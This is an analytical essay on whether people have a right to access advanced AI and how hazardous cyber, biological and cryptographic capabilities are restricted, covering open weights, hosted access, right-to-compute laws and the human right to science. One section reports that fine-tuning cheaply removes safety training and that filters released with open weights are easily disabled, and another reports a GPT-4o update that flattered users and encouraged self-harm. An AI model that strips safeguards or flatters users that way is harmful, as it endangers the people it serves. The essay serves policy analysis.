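# Claims to a right of access to AI and restrictions on dangerous capabilities

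## What does access to AI mean, and which capabilities are restricted?

In policy and law, the question of access to artificial intelligence is who may use advanced AI models, on what terms, and who decides. The models in dispute are general-purpose, so the same model can draft a contract, write software or help plan a laboratory experiment. Developers withhold some models and functions from most users, sometimes on a government's orders, because these could help someone break into a computer network or make a pathogen. Many users, researchers and governments, some in poor countries, claim a right to the technology, or at least to a share of its benefits.

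In these arguments, "access" means very different things. A finance ministry may have data centres in mind, a university researcher a file to download, and a patient just a better diagnosis. These kinds of access differ a good deal in what a supplier can control and in what people lose if they are refused.

### How developers build and run a model

A trained model is a very large set of numbers called weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of simple processing units joined by connections, with each weight setting the strength of one connection. During training, developers feed the network enormous quantities of text, images or sound, and when its output is inaccurate, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve later attempts. The first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised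 chips. Training a single large language model can cost $300–400 million, according to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026).

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a much smaller, chosen set of examples. A hospital group might fine-tune a general model on radiological images, and developers use the same technique to make a model refuse dangerous requests. Inference is running a model to produce an answer to a user's request, which leaves the weights unchanged. Running one copy costs much less than training the model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) estimated that one copy might need only a few dozen chips, though a popular service needs thousands to keep up with its users. Across all users, according to the paper, most of the computing power available for AI went into running models rather than training them. Anyone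 who obtains the weights therefore avoids the cost of training but still has to pay to run the model. "Compute" is the usual name for the chips, data centres and electricity that training and running require.

### Five things a supplier can share

Published knowledge (papers, algorithms and data) is the hardest of the five to control. Once people have downloaded a paper, taking down the original does little to stop its spread. Sastry and colleagues write that the US government tried and failed to restrict RSA, an encryption method, in the 1970s.

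A model's outputs and services are finished results, such as a translation, a weather warning or a corrected piece of code, that people can receive without interacting with the model themselves. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, argues that the greatest danger lies in direct access, where a malicious user can try to steer the model, and that someone who receives only a patch for a software flaw presents much less risk. That seems right for a patch, but outputs in bulk can pose a greater risk because a developer can use a stronger model's answers to train a smaller "student" model with some of the same abilities, a technique called distillation.

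Hosted access lets users send requests to a model that stays on the computers of its developer or a cloud provider. *Structured access* (Shevlane, 2022) made an early case for such arrangements, arguing that they give more control over use than decisions about which information to disclose. The supplier can keep records. According to the product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic retains data from that model, which is unusually strong in cybersecurity and biology, for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. The supplier can also switch a model off, as Anthropic did with the earlier Mythos 5 after a June 2026 US order concerning two of its models. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 through vetted access, a stricter form of hosting in which the supplier admits only users it has checked and approved.

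The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training, for anyone to download, run and modify. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, object to calling such models "open source" because developers often withhold the training data and code. Without these, people who download a model can change it but can't rebuild it from scratch.

Finally, compute is physical, so while one customer uses a chip's capacity, nobody else can. Whoever possesses the chip can exclude others from using it. A cloud provider can therefore end a rental, but a manufacturer largely loses that power once it sells its chips. Large data centres are hard to hide, but a regulator needs reports from the owner to learn which models run inside one, and Sastry and colleagues concede that such reporting raises privacy concerns.

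| What the supplier shares | Does one person's use leave less for others? | Can the supplier watch the use? | Can the supplier withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published knowledge | No | No | No |
| Outputs and services | Not a finished result; new ones take compute | Only up to delivery | Future service, yes; delivered results, no |
| Hosted access | Yes, because each request takes compute | Yes | Yes |
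| Open weights | No, though running them takes compute | No | No |
| Compute | Yes | In part | Rented capacity, yes; sold chips, hardly |

Research papers and model weights cost suppliers almost nothing to share with one more person, but nobody can recall them after release, which complicates the case for both access and restriction. Suppliers can't cite scarcity as a reason to refuse access, so they have to cite danger or lost revenue. Hosted access and compute are easier to share cautiously, but somebody has to pay for every additional user.

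Access to AI can also be widened or restricted through compute. *Democratising AI* (2023) treats wider access to compute as a way of letting poorer groups build models, but notes that limits on it can hinder people who would build or modify large models for harm. Such limits may be becoming less effective. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, cites an estimate that the efficiency of language models doubles about every 8.4 months, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 13 months. If that continues, a limit on chips that keeps some capability out of reach now will not do so for long.

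### Why safeguards stay behind when the weights leave

The public uses a hosted model through a larger system that the supplier controls. Filters screen requests and answers, other software looks for patterns of abuse, and staff can close accounts. A developer who releases a model's weights can publish filters with them, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that anyone who has the model can trivially disable the filters.

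When a developer trains a model to refuse certain requests, that training is part of the weights that users download, but further fine-tuning can undo it cheaply. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects experiments on this, including one in which Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of compute. Llama 2 is now old, but the weakness persisted after it. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that a few dozen training examples and a few minutes could be enough to remove such training.

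*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) reports the institute's finding and argues that restricting weights would miss the real weakness, because many companies sell fine-tuning as a hosted service, and researchers have used such a service to strip the safeguards from OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo. The argument is partly right, since hosting lets a supplier try to control use but doesn't guarantee success. Still, a host can inspect the training examples, refuse the job or stop selling the service, and it can do none of these things once someone else has the weights.

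Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference between hosted and open-weight models with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. It could stop distributing the file, but copies already downloaded would remain in use.

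Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is a more durable protection, because fine-tuning then has less to restore. Casper and colleagues review several studies that substantially reduced a model's knowledge of biological-risk topics this way, although an attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective. They leave open whether filtering could work for computer hacking, since the knowledge needed for attack is so closely tied to the knowledge needed for defence.

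### Which capabilities count as hazardous?

A hazardous capability is something a model can do that would materially help a user cause grave harm. The most relevant here are carrying out cyberattacks, making biological weapons and attacking cryptography. All three are dual-use, meaning they have both good and harmful uses.

In cybersecurity, engineers and intruders can use the same search to find a flaw, whether to repair it or exploit it. The evidence of actual harm is most direct in this area. Bengio and colleagues cite AI companies' analyses of real operations in which criminals and state-linked groups used AI tools.

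In biology, knowing how a pathogen infects people and escapes immunity helps in designing both vaccines and weapons. Several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make such weapons. The concern rests more on this uncertainty than on recorded injuries.

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages private and lets a bank confirm that an instruction is genuine. If someone finds a way to break a cipher, its designers learn that they need to replace it, but an eavesdropper can use the same method to read what the cipher protects. Replacing a cipher across millions of devices can take years, so the eavesdropper may well benefit first.

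Developers often restrict particular functions rather than whole models. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model, but Fable, the version for general use, has safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the first such public version came out less than three months after the company had confined this class of model to a handful of organisations. For most people, the difference between Fable and Mythos is slight. On one test of scientific work, Anthropic reports scores of 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos. But a virologist or a network defender may need the blocked functions for their work.

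### What kind of claim, and against whom?

Epic, a Wisconsin company that sells health records software to hospitals, used Anthropic's Mythos to examine its own product. The model found ways for an intruder to reach patient data undetected, and Epic paused some product development to fix them, according to *Epic Turns To AI To Patch Security Flaws In Health Records System* (Hook, 2026). A reporter quoted in the article imagined a hacker deleting penicillin allergies from thousands of records without leaving a trace, but the model had not shown that an intruder could alter records.

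Suppose a hospital's own security team wants the same tool for systems that Epic does not supply. The team would ask the model where an intruder could get in, and an intruder would ask much the same thing, so the model's supplier cannot reliably tell them apart by the wording of the request. Refusing both would leave the hospital exposed to attackers who have found other tools, but serving both may help an attacker. *CHAI creates work group to counter frontier AI model cybersecurity risks* (Hughes, 2026) reports on a health industry effort to write playbooks for defending against these models and for using them.

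The kind of claim the hospital makes determines what it may demand. It might claim a liberty, in which case it has found a willing supplier or downloaded open weights and wants the state to leave it alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a narrower notion, the "privilege", under which a licensed driver has no duty not to drive. Atlantic OER's *Rights and Privileges* adds that nobody has to provide the driver with a vehicle. People who claim a liberty to use AI usually want both this permission and a duty on others not to interfere.

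Claiming an entitlement to AI is different, because it means demanding that someone provide it. Under the encyclopedia's definition, one person has a claim that another do something only if the other owes them a duty to do it. An entitlement to AI therefore requires a provider who has that duty. For hosted access or compute, the provider must also cover the cost.

Or the hospital might ask only for a share of the gains. Secure records would satisfy it, and if a supplier used Mythos to repair the software, nobody at the hospital would need to use the model. The gains can also be financial. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) lists spreading AI profits as an aim in its own right, with goals such as easing the burden of job losses and preventing a wider gap between leading and lagging nations. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026)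 defend a universal claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. They distinguish this claim from a mere opportunity to benefit, freedom from obstruction, and a right to a say in how the technology is governed.

A restriction can violate one kind of claim to access without violating the others. A law against downloading model weights interferes with a liberty even if every hospital receives free security patches. A chip shortage doesn't restrict anyone's liberty, so only people who think someone owes them compute would see it as a violation of their rights. If a private company rejects an application for vetted access, the applicant has a complaint against the company only if the company owed them access.

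The duty might fall on the hospital's own state, on another state or on a company. Human rights law, including the right to science, places duties primarily on states. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh acknowledge this and treat as an open question whether technologists must fulfil such duties, even where people have valid claims. But a company decides day to day who passes its vetting, and its home government can overrule it. Anthropic restored Mythos 5, with the US government's approval, for a set of US organisations. A hospital in a country with no leading developer has its clearest claim against its own government, which may have no authority over the model.

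## Do people have a moral claim to share in AI?

A hospital with no contract, statute or treaty to rely on may still believe it ought to benefit from AI. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh defend that belief. Their "Central Claim" is that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, even people who had no direct part in making it. Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would have to share the benefits.

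They open with two inventions. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed the obstetric forceps, which could save mother and child in difficult births when the alternatives were often fatal. The family kept the instrument secret for more than three generations to protect their business, hiding it in bags and under surgical drapes. The Flemish surgeon Jan Palfijn published a similar device in 1723, and within a decade surgeons were adopting forceps as standard practice. Volvo, by contrast, patented the three-point seat belt that its engineer Nils Bohlin invented in 1959 but let other manufacturers use the design without paying royalties. Estimates of the lives saved in the United States alone run from 250,000 to 350,000.

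The comparison shows that secrecy can do harm. It helps less with the hardest cases in AI, because people can use some AI capabilities to attack others, which isn't true of seat belts. The Chamberlens withheld the forceps for money, but a developer that withholds a model's ability to break into computer networks may have a better reason, such as preventing attacks. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that some limits on sharing knowledge of dual-use technology may be necessary, and they write that developers can deliver the benefit through tools or services instead.

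### Five arguments for sharing

The Central Claim covers only technologies, such as electricity, that could change many aspects of life and create enormous value if people distribute and use them well. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh expect AI to qualify but allow that it might not.

Their most familiar argument is from human rights. If people have a right to health, and a certain drug is the only way to stop an epidemic, they have a claim to the drug. The authors use a short list of rights tied to basic needs, to avoid depending on a long and disputed one. This gives people a strong claim, but only until those needs are met. A more immediate difficulty is that people can usually secure their basic rights without AI. The authors accept that AI might be necessary for some tasks, such as predicting extreme weather, but is not yet important enough for many standard uses. They respond by requiring only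 that a technology be the best feasible means of securing a right, and by noting that what counts as a decent minimum rises as technology advances. This looser test covers more of AI but is easier to dispute, since a health minister can reasonably answer that a clinic needs nurses more than it needs an AI model.

Philosophers also disagree about who must provide the technology. Some put the duty on states first and pass it to wealthier nations or capable companies when a state fails. Others think everyone has the duty from the start, with discretion over how to fulfil it. On the second view, a developer could choose whom to help, so no particular hospital could insist on being served.

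Beneficence, the duty to do good, applies even where nobody is in desperate need. Its most demanding version, act consequentialism, requires everyone to bring about the best outcome they can. Many people reject it as too demanding, so Gabriel and Kasirzadeh use a milder principle, that if we can do something extraordinarily good at little cost to ourselves, we ought to do it. This covers any benefit a technology can bring, with no upper limit. Training a large model seems expensive, but they reply that the cost is small relative to the possible gains. However, if any cost counts as minor whenever the gain is large enough, the milder principle becomes nearly as demanding as act consequentialism. A better reply might be that by the time anyone asks a developer to share a model, the developer has already paid to train it. Even then, a company that expects to give everything away may not pay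 to train the next model.

Luck egalitarians offer another argument. They hold that it is unfair for some people to be worse off than others through no fault of their own, and that the fortunate should help to correct this. For example, a child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before the age of five than a child born in a high-income country. The argument applies worldwide and to every advanced technology for as long as the unfairness lasts. Critics ask why the fortunate should share technology and not just money. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that the money isn't arriving and that technology shapes what people can do later. A deeper objection is that we owe a remedy only for wrongs we have done, or only to people with whom we share certain institutions. People who believe this can agree that the child's situation is terrible and still deny that a software company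 in California has a duty to remedy it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede that defenders of the argument may simply have to stand by it despite this objection.

One argument for sharing AI is that the companies that build it should repay the people whose work they rely on. These companies drew on centuries of logic and mathematics, on publicly funded science and on data that other people produced, and they still depend on miners, teachers and taxpayers. Robert Nozick, a libertarian philosopher, argued that people who passively benefit from a public good do not usually have to pay for it. But AI developers actively use public knowledge, on an industrial scale, to make products they can sell, so the case that they owe something is fairly good. It is harder to show that they owe it to everyone, including young children and the inhabitants of remote islands. One practical answer is that nobody can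 trace contributions finely enough to leave anyone out. That may justify including such people in a payment, though it doesn't show that they earned it.

A final argument for sharing AI appeals to injustice in the world economy. Governments enforce trade rules that often protect industries in rich countries while destabilising those in poor ones, and international practice lets political elites appropriate their countries' natural resources. People live under these rules whether or not they agreed to them, and about 650 million go hungry. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that those who gain from an unjust system share a duty to remedy it, regardless of how any particular technology was invented. A follower of the American political philosopher John Rawls might object that principles of distributive justice apply only within a single society. One could also accept that the system is unjust but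 conclude that rich governments should change the trade rules. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh agree that wealthy nations or the system's main beneficiaries should act first, but they think that if these fail to act, the duty extends to others with the power to help.

The five arguments are offered as a cumulative case for a *pro tanto* entitlement, one that counts but that other considerations can outweigh. Its strength varies considerably between claimants. Someone whose child needs a diagnosis that only AI can provide can appeal to all five arguments, while a profitable firm in a rich country that wants the strongest model instead of the second strongest has very little support for its claim.

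### What a claim to benefit leaves open

A developer could satisfy the Central Claim without releasing a model's weights. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh call the claim largely "mechanism agnostic". They would accept free or subsidised access, a public service, a share of the profits, or an ordinary market whose prices don't exclude too many people. They also mention a proposed "Windfall Trust", which would receive a percentage of the returns from advanced AI on behalf of all living people.

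A claim to share in a technology does not include a say in how it is governed, though the authors think people probably have a separate claim to that. In practice, a company might provide a free medical service to a whole country and still decide alone which languages it supports and when to withdraw it.

In another way, the claim goes beyond access, because a mere opportunity to benefit does not satisfy it. About two billion people lack internet access, so a developer that only publishes a model's weights gives them no direct benefit.

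### Inventors and people at risk

Inventors also have claims. Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which says that everyone may share in scientific advancement, also protects the "moral and material interests" of authors. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh grant that effort and skill may deserve a larger return, and that investors need some return if they are to keep paying for research, but they reject a moral right to exclusive benefit. Libertarians often derive such a right from self-ownership, arguing that people own their labour and therefore own what they make with it. However, owning something imposes a duty on everyone else to leave it alone, and it is hard to explain how one person's invention could bind strangers who never agreed to it.

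Exclusive control can also slow later work. *Should we try to patent the sun?* (Hung, Mackenzie and Katrak, 2026) cites research on the human genome by the economist Heidi Williams, who found 20 to 30 percent less follow-on research and product development for genes that the company Celera held as intellectual property. The finding is evidence against the idea that strong ownership always serves progress, but it doesn't show how many genes a private company would have sequenced without the prospect of owning the results.

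The inventor's claim and the reply to it have little to do with danger. If a company withholds a model because intruders could use it against hospitals, its justification rests on the patients' interests. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mention people at risk only briefly, in a list of further arguments for sharing. They note that developing an advanced technology often creates widespread risks, and that the people exposed may deserve compensation.

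But the same thought can also support restriction. A patient would surely prefer untampered records to a payment afterwards, and no payment helps someone who has died. People who don't use AI can also be at risk, because someone who has never been online can still catch an engineered pathogen. That person may have a claim both to share in what AI can do and to have certain functions kept from other people. A supplier can often respect both claims, for example by using a model to repair a hospital's software without giving others access to the model. The claims conflict when a virologist needs the blocked functions to develop a vaccine, because the benefit then depends on using the hazardous capability itself.

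### The right to development and a new right to AI

Governments of poorer countries can also appeal to the right to development, which does not depend on a theory of luck or beneficence. Kriebitz, Corrigan and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI*, trace this right to a 1986 UN declaration. It entitles all peoples and individuals to take part in, contribute to and enjoy economic, social, cultural and political development. Because peoples hold the right as well as individuals, a whole country can complain that it is falling behind. Kriebitz and colleagues warn that AI could deepen existing economic and digital divides.

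The right to development has weaker legal standing than its wording suggests. Kriebitz and colleagues describe it as historically more contested than cultural rights. The UN General Assembly declaration that sets it out does not bind states as a treaty does. Article 22 of the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights is binding, but only on African states, and the companies with the most capable models are based elsewhere.

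Even so, the right gives countries a forum to argue the point. UN Geneva (2025) listed AI, climate finance and tariffs among the topics for that year's session of the Expert Mechanism on the Right to Development, a UN advisory body. The UN Human Rights Office's *Call for input for EMRTD study* (2025) then invited submissions for a study on AI, cultural rights and development. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, replied that rules on AI must mandate technology transfer and capacity building, without restrictive intellectual property barriers. This demand goes well beyond the Central Claim, which a share of the profits might satisfy.

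Others use the right to development to object to the AI now on offer. IT for Change's *Joint Submission to the Call for Input for EMRTD Study*, written with the Center for Global Digital Justice, warns that the current course of AI could perpetuate a "neo-colonial development project". On this view, cheap hosted access to a foreign company's model might make matters worse, because schools and ministries would come to depend on a service controlled from abroad. The right to development may therefore support conflicting aims for a government that wants both fast access to AI for its hospitals and independence from foreign suppliers.

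Some people want a right that names AI directly. *Make access to AI a human right* (2025), a column in the Manila Bulletin, proposes a right to "capable, safe AI", provided partly through libraries, schools and clinics. The right would guarantee a minimum level of access, expressly not unlimited use, and would let people opt out and reach a human being. The column's best argument is that, as employers, lenders and public agencies use AI to judge people, fairness requires that those people have AI of their own to check and contest the decisions.

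But the columnist also writes that human rights are about capabilities rather than gadgets, which rather weakens the proposal. A student with no chemistry teacher already has a right to education, and can argue that an AI tutor is now the best way to provide it. If existing rights are enough to support such claims, adding a new one risks what philosophers call rights inflation: the longer the list grows, the more easily governments can treat everything on it as an aspiration. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh have a similar worry. They note that international law now recognises even a right to paid holidays, and decline to base their case on so long a list. In the columnist's favour, people also managed without electricity and the internet until both became necessary for ordinary life. An explicit right might push governments to pay for access before AI reaches that point.

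Hung and colleagues prefer to rely on the existing right to science. They would make access the default, "with justified exceptions", and they say the right does not require sharing every dangerous dual-use technology with everyone. Under their approach, whoever restricts a model must give reasons, which is probably more useful to a refused applicant than a new right would be.

### The right to compute

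Since 2025, legislators in several US states have taken up a "right to compute", which doesn't require anyone to provide anything. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), the first such law, protects the liberty to own and use "computational resources" for lawful purposes. The definition includes hardware, software, algorithms and machine learning, so it would seem to cover a person who runs downloaded model weights at home. State and local governments may restrict that liberty only where the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest.

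The wording resembles strict scrutiny, a test that US courts use for some restrictions on fundamental rights and that laws rarely survive, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Most economic regulation faces a far easier test. The essay *The Right to Compute* complains that a court will uphold an ordinary economic law if the judge can think of any justification for it.

Montana's Act names four interests that count as compelling:

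- making sure that critical infrastructure under AI control has a risk management policy;
- dealing with deception and fraud;
- protecting people, especially minors, from those who knowingly distribute deepfakes and other harmful synthetic content;
- preventing or abating nuisances from data centres.

The list omits biological weapons and cyberattacks, although the preamble acknowledges concern that some uses of powerful computing may endanger public health and safety. Because the list is open-ended, Montana could still argue that keeping a pathogen-design tool out of circulation is a compelling interest. It would also have to show that nothing less restrictive would work.

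The infrastructure rule is also milder than the one first proposed. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* reports that legislators dropped a requirement that operators be able to shut such systems down and kept only the risk policy. Operators don't have to write that policy until after they deploy the system.

Barkley and Chinault work for the Abundance Institute, which campaigns for these laws. They give the example of a family that needs special approval because its home server is "too powerful". They want governments to punish harmful conduct rather than restrict computing capacity. This makes sense for fraud, since a court can punish the offender and compensate the victim, but it suits hazardous capabilities poorly, because a prosecution may come after mass casualties and nobody can recall the weights. They do accept narrow restrictions with a strong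 justification, so whether their approach could prevent such harm depends largely on whether a court would accept evidence of danger before anyone had been hurt.

Elsewhere the movement has had mixed results. Arizona passed a narrower law that stops local governments from restricting computing at home. The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act*, in the version a House committee reported, would bind state agencies and local governments but not the legislature. Among other exceptions, it has one for the reliable operation of critical infrastructure, which might support limits on hacking tools. In New Hampshire, the House rejected a constitutional amendment in January 2026, as LegiScan's *NH CACR6* (2025) records. The House then passed an ordinary bill in March, but the Senate sent it to interim study in May, according to the docket for the New Hampshire General Court's *relative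 to the right to compute* (2026). The amendment would have given stronger protection than a statute, because legislatures can repeal or override their own statutes, including Montana's.

Right-to-compute laws may benefit large companies most. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* points out that the bills are appearing as some of the world's largest companies race to build data centres. The liberty to use a computer does not help a resident who cannot afford one. Montana's Act does not change federal law, so it would not have stopped the June 2026 order that led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5. Because it limits only government, if Anthropic refused a Montana hospital vetted access, the hospital could not use the Act to challenge the refusal.

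## What does the human right to science cover, and does it reach AI?

Montana's Act stops a government from interfering with people who already have a computer. The human right to science is older and also obliges governments to provide things. It is based on two texts. Under Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948, everyone has the right to "share in scientific advancement and its benefits". Under Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (ICESCR), a 1966 treaty, states recognise everyone's right to "enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications".

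Alongside this right, both articles include the right to take part in cultural life and authors' right to protection of their "moral and material interests" in what they produce. Article 15 also commits states to conserving, developing and spreading science, and to respecting the freedom that research needs.

### Who pressed for the right

Yu (2025), in *The Complex Interplay Between Intellectual Property and the Right to Science*, traces the wording of the right to a first draft by John Humphrey, who directed the UN's human rights division. Humphrey borrowed from a declaration that countries of the Americas adopted in Bogotá seven months before the Universal Declaration. The drafters had just lived through a war in which Nazi Germany and Stalinist Russia conscripted scientists and engineers, and they disagreed about how far to steer science towards good ends.

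The Soviet delegate, Alexei Pavlov, called the benefits of science "the heritage of mankind" and proposed a clause requiring science to serve progress, democracy and peace. Other delegates rejected the clause because they feared that governments would use it to justify political control of research. As a result, a government that wants to restrict a hazardous AI model must justify the restriction under the Covenant's separate test for limits, rather than simply declare that harmful science falls outside the article.

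At one stage the drafters deleted the word "benefits", which left only a right to share in scientific advancement. Guy Pérez Cisneros of Cuba proposed restoring it because not everyone is gifted enough to contribute to science. René Cassin of France agreed, and the proposal passed unanimously. Without the word "benefits", a patient who will never do research would have had a much weaker claim to a new treatment.

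The protection for authors was more contested. Cassin's draft included it, but Eleanor Roosevelt for the United States and Geoffrey Wilson for Britain objected, and Wilson and India's Hansa Mehta argued against singling out any special group. The protection was kept, and the three rights went into the Covenant together on a proposal from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture.

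### Which states does it bind?

The Universal Declaration is not a treaty. Yu reports that many commentators now regard it as customary international law, which binds states without their signature, but a right that governments ignored for sixty years would be hard to establish through custom. The Covenant binds only the states that ratify it. The United States signed in 1977 but has never ratified, so it has not accepted the duties in Article 15. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Singapore have not joined either. China ratified in 2001, and Britain, France, Germany, Japan and India are also parties.

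The United States has not ratified the Covenant, which is a serious gap for AI because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all American companies. A hospital in Kenya can invoke the Covenant against the Kenyan government, but not against a US government order that cuts off its access to a model.

Enforcement is weak even among the parties. An optional protocol lets individuals complain to the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, the 18 independent experts who monitor the Covenant, but only against states that have accepted the procedure. In the United Nations' *Closing of session* (2026), a transcript from February, the Committee's chair reports decisions on 42 complaints, all about housing. The chair adds that 21 states have not yet submitted their first report, and that 15 of those reports are more than ten years late.

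### How the Committee reads the right

The main guide to Article 15 is *General comment No. 25* (2020), by the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. A general comment is a committee's interpretation of its treaty. States don't vote on it and it doesn't bind them by itself, but it carries considerable authority. In 2010 the International Court of Justice said it should give "great weight" to the interpretations of another UN treaty committee, though in 2021 it departed from a different committee's reading of "national origin" in the treaty against racial discrimination. Campaigners can make general comments sound more like legislation than they are. CESR, an economic and social rights organisation, wrote that a later comment on the environment "clearly dictates" remedies for victims. A government may disagree with *General comment No. 25*, but it then needs to offer a better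 reading of Article 15.

The Committee starts from UNESCO's definition of science as an organised attempt to understand causes by studying phenomena objectively, sharing findings and data, and submitting them to peer review. It adds that knowledge counts as science only if it rests on critical inquiry and is open to testing. Science covers both the process and its results, and its "applications" include technology, such as information and communications technology. AI therefore falls within the right, even when a company keeps its methods secret. The company's research may not count as science in UNESCO's sense, since nobody outside can check it, but the resulting model is still a technology derived from science.

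The benefits of science include material products such as vaccines, fertilisers and instruments, scientific knowledge itself, and the part science plays in forming citizens who can think critically. The Committee also rejects a rigid division between scientists who produce science and a public that only receives its benefits. It points out that the French, Spanish and Russian versions of the Universal Declaration use verbs meaning "participate" where the English has "share", and concludes that Article 15 includes a right to take part in science. The right therefore covers experimenting with a model, even for a student who could get the finished answers elsewhere.

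Suppose a health ministry is considering AI software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis. The Committee sets out four standards for judging what the ministry does, besides the freedom of research:

- *Availability* means that the science is actually happening and spreading, which takes laboratories, libraries, internet networks and money.
- *Accessibility* means that people can use the application without discrimination, learn about its risks and benefits, and have an open opportunity to take part in the science.
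- *Quality* means the most advanced science that is also generally accepted and verifiable, with regulation and certification where necessary.
- *Acceptability* means that the ministry explains and adapts the software for different cultures and for people with particular needs, and that the research behind it met ethical standards.

The rest of the definition makes it hard for a campaigner to cite "most advanced" in demanding the newest model for every clinic. A model that came out last month will seldom be generally accepted, and certifying it for medical use takes time. An older system with published trials may well meet the quality standard better.

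### What governments must do

The right includes both freedoms and entitlements, so it covers the liberty to use AI and the claim that somebody should provide it. The Committee divides the resulting duties as is usual in human rights law.

A state's duty to *respect* the right means that it should not interfere with it, for instance through arbitrary limits on internet access or unjustified obstacles to scientists working with colleagues abroad. The duty to *protect* means that a state must prevent universities, laboratories and other private bodies from applying discriminatory criteria or blocking access to knowledge. The duty to *fulfil*, which costs the most, means that states should use the maximum of their available resources to overcome the hurdles people face in benefiting from new technologies, and should make applications as affordable as possible for those who need them.

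A poor country may take years to fulfil the right completely, but it must begin promptly, and there is a strong presumption against backward steps. The Committee's examples of these include legal changes that reduce international scientific collaboration.

Some duties take priority as "core obligations". States must remove laws and policies that unjustifiably limit access to scientific knowledge and its applications, and must ensure access to applications that are "critical" to people's health or to their other rights under the Covenant. They must also adopt a national framework law with remedies. A state that falls short must show that it made every reasonable effort. Whether the duty to ensure access covers an AI application depends on whether the application is "critical". The X-ray software might be critical in a district with no radiologist, but it is only useful in a city hospital that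 has ten.

The duties also extend abroad. Richer states should help to build research and training in developing countries, and should regulate access to research results so that people there can afford the products. The Committee warns against advising poor states to concentrate on applied science alone, because that widens the gap in knowledge and power. This warning is hard to reconcile with the view that finished AI services are all a poor country needs. But the Committee also wants benefits shared "with due incentives and regulations", and it asks states to make agreements against dangerous technologies, including autonomous weapons that use AI.

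Companies have no direct duties under the Covenant. The Committee puts the obligation on states, which should require human rights due diligence from businesses, "especially in the case of big technology companies", and should supervise the multinationals they control, including their conduct abroad. If Britain or France failed to regulate a developer under its control, a user harmed overseas could argue that the state had neglected this duty. A user of an American model could not make the same argument against the United States, which has not ratified the Covenant.

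### Authors, developers and everyone else

The authors' clause gives AI developers little to set against the public's right. In a general comment of 2005, the Committee distinguished the human right of authors from ordinary intellectual property and concluded that companies' entitlements do not have human rights protection. Yu explains that the moral interests are mainly about recognition, such as being named on a patent, and that the material interests extend only as far as an adequate standard of living. An engineer may have such a claim, but it does not cover the employer's market value.

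Yu therefore argues that a human right takes precedence when it conflicts with the purely commercial side of intellectual property, but that two conflicting human rights must be balanced. One of the methods Yu describes for balancing them is "just remuneration", under which the public gets access and the author gets paid.

Generative AI produces both conflicts at once. A patient who needs a diagnosis may have a claim that outranks a developer's trade secret. But a novelist whose books went into the training data is an author in the full sense of Article 15, and can argue that the model threatens the novelist's livelihood. The principle of just remuneration would support paying the novelist more readily than letting the novelist veto the model. IT for Change complains that debate on AI and cultural rights has focused too narrowly on questions like this one, and the novelist's dispute does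 have little bearing on whether a clinic in a poor country can use the model at all.

Yu's discussion of generative AI is mostly about regulation. He writes that the right to science entitles people to the benefits of AI, which at first glance calls for more of it. But the drafters also wanted to prevent a repeat of wartime abuses, and the Committee asks states to regulate technologies that endanger other rights. Yu concludes that the right can have an "enabling" function, supporting new forms of access, or a "constraining" one, supporting controls. It can also have a "discursive" function, between the other two, where it lends weight to an argument without settling the outcome. For this reason, he warns against treating human rights as trump cards.

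This explains well why campaigners for open models and campaigners for strict controls can both cite Article 15, but a judge could not use it to decide which side should win. Yu notes that drug companies have tended to lump legitimate generic medicines together with counterfeits, and he reports fears that developers of new products, including AI, will use safety and quality as pretexts for stronger intellectual property protection. A developer that cites danger when it refuses access may be sincere, but the refusal also protects its revenue, so a regulator would want separate evidence of the danger.

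### UN statements on AI

The Committee devoted five paragraphs of the 2020 comment to new technologies. It expected AI to bring enormous gains in productivity but also unemployment and discrimination. It called for global regulation, for systems whose decisions can be explained to people, and for control of data in line with human rights. Writing more than two years before the release of ChatGPT, the Committee did not consider who should be able to use large language models.

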